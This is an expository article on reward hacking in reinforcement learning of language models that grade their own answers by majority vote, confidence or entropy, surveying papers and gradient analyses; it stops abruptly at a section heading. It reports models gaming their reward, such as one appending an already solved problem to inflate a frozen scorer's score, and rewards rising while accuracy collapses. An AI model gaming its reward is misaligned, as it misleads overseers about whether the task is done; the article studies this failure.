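# Reward hacking with self-generated intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning

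## Intrinsic rewards and how they come apart from the task

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions with a number called the reward and making high-scoring actions more likely. For a large language model, the action is usually a written answer. In mathematics and programming, the reward normally comes from checking that answer against a stored reference answer or a set of tests. An intrinsic reward instead comes from the model's own outputs, for instance from how confident the model is in an answer or how often it gives the same answer over several attempts at a problem.

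Intrinsic rewards need no labelled data, and several groups have reported early gains with them. But the reward can keep rising while the model's performance on the task stays flat or declines. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended purpose.

### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat this as a chain of decisions in which the state is the question plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Viewed as a distribution over answers to a prompt, the model is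 called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for prompt $x$, answer $y$ and parameters $\theta$. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

The aim is to raise the expected reward. A checker that marks answers 0 or 1 offers no slope to climb, so policy-gradient methods work on the probabilities of the answers instead. For each rollout they compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes that rollout more likely, and they move along it in proportion to the reward. They also subtract a baseline $b$, which reduces noise and leaves the average direction alone so long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard identity:

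$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$$

The quantity $R(y) - b$ is the rollout's *advantage*. If it is positive, the update makes the rollout more likely; if negative, less likely.

Something has to supply the baseline. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of that network with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Their method samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in their experiments), takes the group's mean reward as the baseline, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues later removed the division, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always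 gets wrong. That leaves the mean-centred advantage:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each advantage and never its sign. (The group mean does include the rollout's own reward, but Bay and Yearick show that this only rescales the update by a constant.)

An important consequence for intrinsic rewards is that if every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts are silent.

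Many training runs also hold the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts weight onto answers that were unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, and they had a reason to want the penalty: their reward came from another trained network, and a policy that pushes too hard against such a network finds its mistakes. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, on the grounds that a rule-based checker marks a strange answer as reliably as a familiar one. This argument gives no cover to intrinsic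 rewards, where the thing that drifts is also the thing that does the marking.

*Entropy*, $-\sum p \log p$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 ($\ln 2$) if the probability is split evenly between two. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 90% for $p = 0.25$ and $k = 8$. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore detects correct answers that the policy can still produce but rarely does. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether untrained models were ready for reinforcement learning, since a checker has nothing to reward if the model never samples a correct answer.

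### Why anyone wants a reward without labels

The dominant method for training reasoning models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This reward is *grounded*, meaning that it depends on something outside the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) credit RLVR with much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science, but give two reasons to look for alternatives. First, people have to produce the reference answers, which takes more work as the problems get harder. Second, as models approach or pass expert ability in a specialised field, fewer people can supply reliable answers.

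Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start from a different shortage, a lack of easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. When a model fails all 128 attempts at each problem in a set, reference answers are available but no rollout matches them, so the groups provide no learning signal and training stalls.

An intrinsic reward can train a *solver* by grading its answers, or a *proposer* by grading the problems it writes for the solver. Among solver rewards, majority voting rewards each rollout that agrees with the most common answer in its group, and self-certainty rewards confident next-token predictions. For the proposer, a learnability reward favors problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Often one base model fills both roles. A bad solver reward directly reinforces wrong answers. If the proposer's reward is bad, the training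 pool fills with useless problems, which harm the solver one step later.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Agreement between answers and a middling success rate are both *proxies*, quantities that training optimises in place of the ability people want. Answers can agree and still be wrong, and a problem can have a middling success rate without being worth practising. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

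Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the real result worse.

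Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. The two rewards rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell by looking whether a given omission is.

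The main theorem applies to any set of policies with some volume (technically, one that contains an open set). On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies alike. On a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward do exist, under a condition on the policies that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects from the original paper. This is little reassurance for gradient training, which moves through a continuum of policies.

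The theorem is perhaps less worrying in practice than it first appears. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the offending policies. Hackability in this sense shows only that hacking is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a looser definition, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. For a language model, that means training past the point where it helps, until the model is worse than when it started.

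Extrinsic rewards can also diverge from the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with two scores, a reward the agent observes and a hidden one that reflects what the designer wanted. In a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one, without any training on the task. Training smaller open models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between the two scores.

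*Decoupling* occurs when the proxy keeps rising while accuracy on the real task stalls or falls. It is easier to establish than hackability because it can be shown by plotting the two measures, without proving a theorem. *Collapse* is a large loss of accuracy or diversity. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

### A measure that moves with the policy

The robot's proxy reward is fixed, so the attic is worth 1 however the robot behaves. An intrinsic reward can change during training because the policy being trained also produces the score. The policy-gradient identity assumes that $R$ is a fixed function of the answer. If $R$ varies smoothly with $\theta$, as self-certainty does, the true gradient of the expected reward has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$, which accounts for how an update changes the scoring. A GRPO-style update omits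 this term. It computes the rewards, treats them as constants, and updates the model, which then scores the next batch. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not strictly cover this case because its proof requires fixed rewards, but their definition of a hackable pair still applies, and a small example satisfies it.

Suppose the policy produces 16 rollouts for a problem whose correct answer is 15. Ten end in 12, four end in 15, and two end in other numbers. Under the true reward the mean is 4/16, or 0.25. Under the majority vote it is 10/16, or 0.625. Subtracting these means gives the advantages:

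| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, true reward | Advantage, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 10 | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| 15 (correct) | 4 | +0.75 | −0.625 |
| Other (wrong) | 2 | −0.25 | −0.625 |

The majority-vote reward makes the wrong answer more likely. It also discourages the correct answer exactly as much as the two stray ones, because it depends only on whether an answer matches the majority.

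Now suppose that after some updates, 14 of 16 rollouts end in 12 and only one in 15. The average majority-vote reward has risen from 0.625 to 0.875, but accuracy on the problem has fallen from 25% to about 6%, and the chance that eight attempts include a correct one has fallen from 90% to 40%. Someone watching only the reward would think the run was going well. If all 16 rollouts come to end in 12, the reward reaches its maximum of 1 and every advantage becomes zero. Introducing the true reward at that stage would not help on this prompt, because all 16 rollouts would score 0 and every advantage would still be zero.

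If the ten rollouts are instead the correct ones, the majority vote and the true reward assign identical advantages. But when the policy never solves a problem and its 16 wrong answers split nine to seven, a checker gives them all zero reward and the policy doesn't change, whereas the majority vote rewards the nine and reinforces a wrong answer. Whether voting helps over a whole training set therefore depends heavily on how often the most common answer is right, and on whether it remains right as often as training continues.

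### How to see it happening

The basic test is to plot the proxy against accuracy on held-out problems with known answers. He and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote as the reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem. Early on, the run matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The test needs labels, which the method was meant to avoid, but labelling a few dozen problems for monitoring is far less work than labelling thousands for training.

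Some signs of reward hacking can be monitored without labels. The usual one is entropy, which He and colleagues saw drop faster under majority voting than under training on true answers. A drop proves little by itself, since entropy also falls when a policy is learning the task. Answer length can be more informative. If the reward is the total probability of the answer, each extra token multiplies it by a number below one, and He and colleagues found that answers got shorter. If the reward is low average entropy per token, a policy can raise it by padding the answer with predictable repetition, which they also observed. Diversity can be monitored too, by counting the distinct final answers in a group or, for a proposer, by measuring the variety of the problems it writes.

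Zuo et al., who introduced majority-vote training as TTRL, and Zhao et al., who proposed self-certainty as a reward, hold that a model can grade its own answers because agreement and confidence tend to go with correctness. He et al., a group that includes Zuo, hold that self-grading only strengthens the answers a model already favours, whether or not they are correct. Huang et al., in R-Zero, and Chen et al., in SQLM, reward a proposer for writing problems that a solver finds moderately difficult, on the view that these are the ones worth training on. Sundaram et al. hold that the proposer should be rewarded only when the solver makes measured progress on real problems.

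## The case for letting a model grade its own answers

When a language model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. This is because correct attempts usually reach the same answer, while wrong attempts are spread over many. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over twenty wrong answers, each wrong answer turns up 3.5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the correct answer will almost always be the most common, even though most attempts are wrong.

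Practitioners had long used majority voting to choose a final answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used it to train the model by rewarding the attempts that agree with the vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar approach with confidence. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar material, and earlier work had used a model's confidence to pick good answers from a set of candidates. The paper's method, Intuitor, rewards that confidence directly.

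The most defensible version of the view is that pretraining leaves a model with more ability than a single attempt shows, and that agreement among its answers, or its confidence in them, is a good enough guide to bring that ability out. These signals have to correlate with correctness on average, though not on every problem, and the correlation must last through training.

### Certainty rewards and agreement rewards

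Certainty rewards look at the probabilities behind each token. Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $|V|$ for its size, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in rollout $y$ and $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, is

$$R_{\text{SC}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

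It is zero if the model finds every token equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out.

Two other methods of 2025, EM-RL (by Agarwal and colleagues) and RENT (by Prabhudesai and colleagues), reward low entropy instead:

$$R_{\text{ent}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the negative of the average entropy per token. (EM-RL takes the sum over tokens, without dividing by length.)

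Entropy and self-certainty can rank two predictions in opposite orders of confidence. In a vocabulary of four tokens, if the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If it instead splits 99.8% evenly between two tokens and gives the other two 0.1% each, the entropy rises to 0.71, which the entropy reward treats as much less confident, but self-certainty also rises, to 2.42, which counts as more confident. Self-certainty averages over the whole vocabulary with equal weight, so it mostly measures how firmly the model rules out unlikely tokens, and splitting probability between two likely ones lowers it only slightly. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased toward long answers than entropy. When they tried the entropy reward on a small model that already tended to repeat itself,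 the model ended up printing the same character for every prompt.

A third certainty reward, in a method called RLSC, is the probability of the whole answer:

$$R_{\text{seq}}(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the reward is the probability the model assigns to its sampled response, its expected value is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$, which is the chance that two independent rollouts match word for word. Rewarding confidence in this case therefore also rewards consistency between samples.

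Agreement rewards relax that to the final answer. If $a(y)$ is the answer extracted from rollout $y$ and $\hat a$ is the most frequent answer among the rollouts for the prompt, TTRL's majority-vote reward is

$$R_{\text{MV}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In TTRL, two different derivations count as agreeing if they reach the same number. The model generates 64 rollouts for the vote and trains on 32 of them. This reward only makes sense where a program can compare final answers. Self-certainty has no such restriction, so Zhao and colleagues could also apply it to programming problems without running any tests.

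### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with seven rollouts per problem. They used the same settings to compare Intuitor with GRPO on the true answers and GRPO on majority votes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-3B. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 test problems from MATH. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval tests whether it can predict a given program's output.

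| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training on the majority vote scored within half a point of training on the true answers, and Intuitor scored two or three points lower. On code, which none of these runs had trained on, Intuitor was clearly ahead. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Intuitor's reward covering the whole chain of reasoning, while the other two rewards cover only the final answer. However, the code result depends on the KL penalty. Without it, Intuitor's LiveCodeBench score dropped to 8.1, below that of the untrained model.

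Larger models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-7B went from 63.6 to 75.0 on MATH-500 under either reward, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 77.0 with Intuitor against 75.8 with true answers. For these models, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and take more rollouts per problem, because the original recipe failed at the start of training.

In the paper's most dramatic result, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. The model had been producing repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format, and the training stopped it. The training didn't teach it arithmetic, which no model learns from 7,500 questions without answers. The gain is still real, and it fits the modest version of the view fairly well. So does the failure of Llama-3.2-3B-Base, a Meta model that also scored near zero in the chat format and stayed near zero after training.

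Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a policy can game self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the answers, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers got much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy did the scoring. They concluded that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents reward hacking, but He and colleagues later reported collapses that make this hard to defend as a general claim.

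TTRL is meant for a slightly different use, where someone has a batch of hard questions but no answer key. It trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Its scores therefore can't be compared with those of ordinary training, but they are a fair test of the method for this use. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, improved its accuracy per attempt from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, from 35.6% to 68.1% on problems from the American AMC competitions, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the harder AIME 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers produced an accuracy curve only slightly higher than TTRL's.

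Gains outside the Qwen family were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. The average answer length on the easiest level fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Some of the improvement probably comes from answers that used to hit the 3,072-token limit and now finish.

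After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own majority vote, the accuracy of its majority answer over 64 samples on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If the training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer more reliably, the accuracy of single attempts should have stopped rising near 66.4%, but it went well past that.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call the "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, voting among the untrained model's answers gave the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answer would have given. This happened because the model's errors were scattered, and its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its attempts. Suppose that of 64 rollouts, 11 share a wrong answer, 4 are correct and 49 have various other wrong answers. The voted label is wrong, but the 49 still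 correctly receive a reward of 0, so 77% of the rewards are right.

Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be 94% accurate on this problem, but it would teach the model nothing. The 77% accuracy of the actual rewards is also misleading, because it doesn't measure how strongly each reward affects the update. The mean reward is 11/64, so the 11 rewarded rollouts, all of them wrong, each get an advantage of +0.83, while the other 53, including the 4 correct ones, each get −0.17. The update therefore pushes hardest toward a wrong answer, which makes training on this problem harmful even though the other 49 rewards happen to be correct.

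Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue more convincingly, in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, that we should look at the whole batch rather than one problem. Training adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch (256 in their runs) and applies a single update to parameters that the prompts share. They found that almost all of the change in a prompt's output comes from the other prompts in the batch. The prompt's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change on two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, and 0.83% on a Llama model with a batch of 64.

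Their clearest illustration uses the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. For 76 prompts in that batch, the majority answer was wrong although some rollouts were right. The majority-vote update over the whole batch still pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of these prompts. For each of them, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update and the direction that true labels would have favoured, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. They then split the cosine into two parts. The prompt's own mislabelled gradient contributed 0.007, and the rest of the batch contributed 0.075, compared with 0.074 under true labels.

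So the question becomes whether the errors of many wrong votes add up to something. Write $G_{\text{gold}}$ for the batch update under true labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ for the one under majority votes. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R_\perp = \frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

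The coefficient $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*. Its only harm is to shorten the step, much as a lower learning rate would. $R_\perp$ is the *misdirection*, the size of the step's sideways part relative to the true update.

Misdirection depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{B}$, or 16 for 256 vectors. If they share even a slight common direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$. With an average cosine of 0.02 between pairs, 256 vectors add up to a length of 39.5. Such a small cosine has a large effect because a batch of 256 contains over 32,000 pairs.

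Proposition 2 of the paper applies this to the errors. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts have a wrong vote. Let $s_e$ be the typical length of the sideways error on such a prompt and $\rho_e$ the average alignment between these errors, and let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the true-label gradients. Then

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

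Take $\varepsilon = 0.3$, equal lengths, $\rho_g = 0.02$ and $B = 256$. The denominator is $1 + 255 \times 0.02 = 6.1$. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e$ is 0 and $R_\perp = \sqrt{0.3/6.1} \approx 0.22$. If they align with one another as much as the true gradients do, $\rho_e$ is 0.02, the numerator becomes $1 + 75.8 \times 0.02 \approx 2.52$, and $R_\perp \approx 0.35$. Larger batches pull the two cases apart:

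| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection, errors share no direction | Misdirection, errors align like true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.30 |

The errors in the first column are unrelated, so they eventually average out whatever their rate. Those in the second column are shared, and they turn the update away from the right direction however large the batch is, though by less than 20 degrees if there is no shrinkage. Shared errors do serious damage when they align much more strongly than the signal does, or when they repeat at every step.

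#### What the measurements show

This argument depends on real voting errors not sharing a direction, so Wilson and colleagues measured whether they do. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, true-label gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 on prompts where the vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the majority-vote errors, the figures were 0.0004 and 0.0002. These values are about as low as for a purely random reward, and they stayed that low after 10 and 20 training steps.

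They also compared the majority-vote and true-label updates directly. A raw cosine would understate the agreement, since even two true-label updates don't agree perfectly when computed on different prompts. So they split the prompts into halves and took three cosines across the halves: majority vote with true labels ($X$), true labels with true labels ($Y$) and majority vote with majority vote ($Z$). The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates would be with unlimited prompts.

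| Model | True with true | Vote with true | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

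Values above 1 are due to sampling error. On all five models, the majority vote and the true labels point in the same direction, within the precision of the data.

These figures exclude silent groups, in which every rollout earned the same true reward. That removes 92 of the 256 prompts in the main batch, although the vote still produces an update on many of those 92. Including them barely changes the corrected cosine (0.985) but raises the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. By my arithmetic, this increases the angle between the actual step and the true one from about 22 degrees to 28.

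The best evidence that the structure of label errors matters more than their rate comes from deliberately corrupting the true labels. If each reward flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the expected update is the true one multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a 30% flip rate, the expected step is 40% as long and points in the same direction. Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B-Base matched this, with corrected cosines between 1.00 and 1.04 for flip rates of 5% to 30%. Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of labels using one rule for every prompt, which selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The corrected cosine fell to 0.77 at 10% and 0.29 at 20%. At 30% it was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right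 answers.

This is bad news for certainty rewards, which favour the same kind of answer on every prompt. On the same responses, Intuitor's reward had a corrected cosine of 0.90 with the true update, or 0.97 after a correction for response length. The length-corrected figures for the two Llama models were 0.79 and 0.76, and the uncorrected figure for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.54. A majority vote differs from the truth only where the majority is wrong, and those errors are specific to each problem, whereas overconfidence is much the same across problems. However, the difference is barely visible in short training runs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.0 points on MATH with self-certainty, 3.6 with majority votes and 5.8 with true answers.

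The theory also explains why the majority answer improves during training. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, or 20%, whereas resampling alone would correct about 7%. Training on the other problems improved these answers through the shared parameters.

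It is less clear what the shared direction consists of, but some of the agreement between the two updates probably comes from learning to finish with a readable answer. At the start of training, the program could not extract an answer from a third of the model's rollouts, and both rewards give such rollouts 0. Finishing with a readable answer helps on every prompt, and the model can learn to do so equally well from the vote or from the true answers.

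#### Where the equivalence ends

Wilson and colleagues call their result local because it compares two updates at the same point in training, and a run consists of many updates. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on identical prompts with either majority votes or true labels, true labels led to higher accuracy. After 20 steps, majority accuracy over 64 samples on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true labels.

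Doubling the number of prompts per batch did not close the gap, so misdirection within a single step can't be the cause. The gap may come partly from how errors build up across steps. The voting errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, far below the 0.40 of the true gradients but above the 0.001 of a random reward, so their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. The runs were also short, at 26 steps, and used only one model. The analysis ended at step 20, after the entropy of the majority-vote run had begun to rise sharply.

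Two practical conditions follow from the theory. First, the votes should come from the current model. At step 20, labels from the frozen starting model were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% correct versus 35%), but they provided only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Second, the problems should be varied. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model makes the same mistake across many problems, because of a widespread misconception, for example, or when training keeps returning to the same few prompts.

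### If random rewards work too

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when a coin toss decided each reward, by 24.1 when they rewarded only *incorrect* answers, and by 13.8 when they rewarded any answer in the right format. Rewards based on majority votes raised it by 27.1 points, and rewards based on the true answers by 29.1. The coin toss therefore produced about four fifths of the majority vote's gain. This complicates TTRL's headline figures, which come from the same model.

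The effect depends heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved under most of the rewards. OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained only from true labels, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from rewards that carried real information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left Llama unchanged or worse. The effect is not reliable even within the Qwen family. A random reward that Zhao and colleagues used as a control badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

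*Spurious Rewards* attributes learning from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its previous value. With a limit of 20%, there is no incentive to raise a token from 1% to above 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to correlate with correct answers.

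A second explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects figures showing that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. One would expect this from a model that is learning to jump from the question to a stored answer, rather than one that is learning to reason. The split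 did not appear in Llama or OLMo, or in Qwen on LiveMathBench, a benchmark chosen as free of leaked problems.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. They traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20. They report that they could raise or lower the contaminated performance by scaling particular neurons in this circuit. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only marginally, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the gains came from better formatting.

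Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which the clipping bias was too small to provide a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also improved, and it treats the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of OLMo-2, attributes the gains to useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce when prompted and that some random updates will reinforce. Low baselines also inflate the reported gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least beat the model's score before reinforcement learning with a few worked examples in its prompt.

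The objection undermines much of the evidence for self-grading that comes from Qwen models on older benchmarks, including the improving majorities. TTRL's rise from 66.4% to 85.2% is on MATH-500, with the same model that had memorised much of that benchmark. Wilson and colleagues' repaired majorities are also on MATH-500, with Qwen3-4B-Base, and Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in the larger Qwen3-8B. Wilson and colleagues did check for overlap between their training problems and the test, but that can't rule out that the model saw the test problems in pretraining.

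The gradient comparison is stronger evidence. It doesn't use a benchmark score, it covers two Llama models, and a random reward run through the same procedure has no consistent direction. Intuitor also raised OLMo-2's score on MATH from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for training with true answers. OLMo-2's training data are public and random rewards do little for it, so I would give this 7-point gain more weight than the 37 points that TTRL added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

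## The case that self-grading only strengthens existing beliefs

A model's test score can rise a lot without the model learning anything new. For example, training might raise its success rate on a problem from 40% to 95%, even though it could already produce the right answer. He et al. argue that intrinsic rewards in general produce gains of this kind, because training concentrates probability on the answers the model already favoured. This *sharpening* helps when the favoured answer is right and entrenches the mistake when it is wrong.

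*Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats self-improvement as training a model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise find by sampling many and keeping the one it rates highest. A paper by He and colleagues adds a convergence theorem for the majority-vote reward. It also makes a much stronger claim, that every intrinsic reward makes the model collapse if training goes on long enough. The theorem holds up fairly well, but it doesn't imply the collapse, and the experiments suggest that the collapse has a different cause.

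### How a majority vote feeds itself

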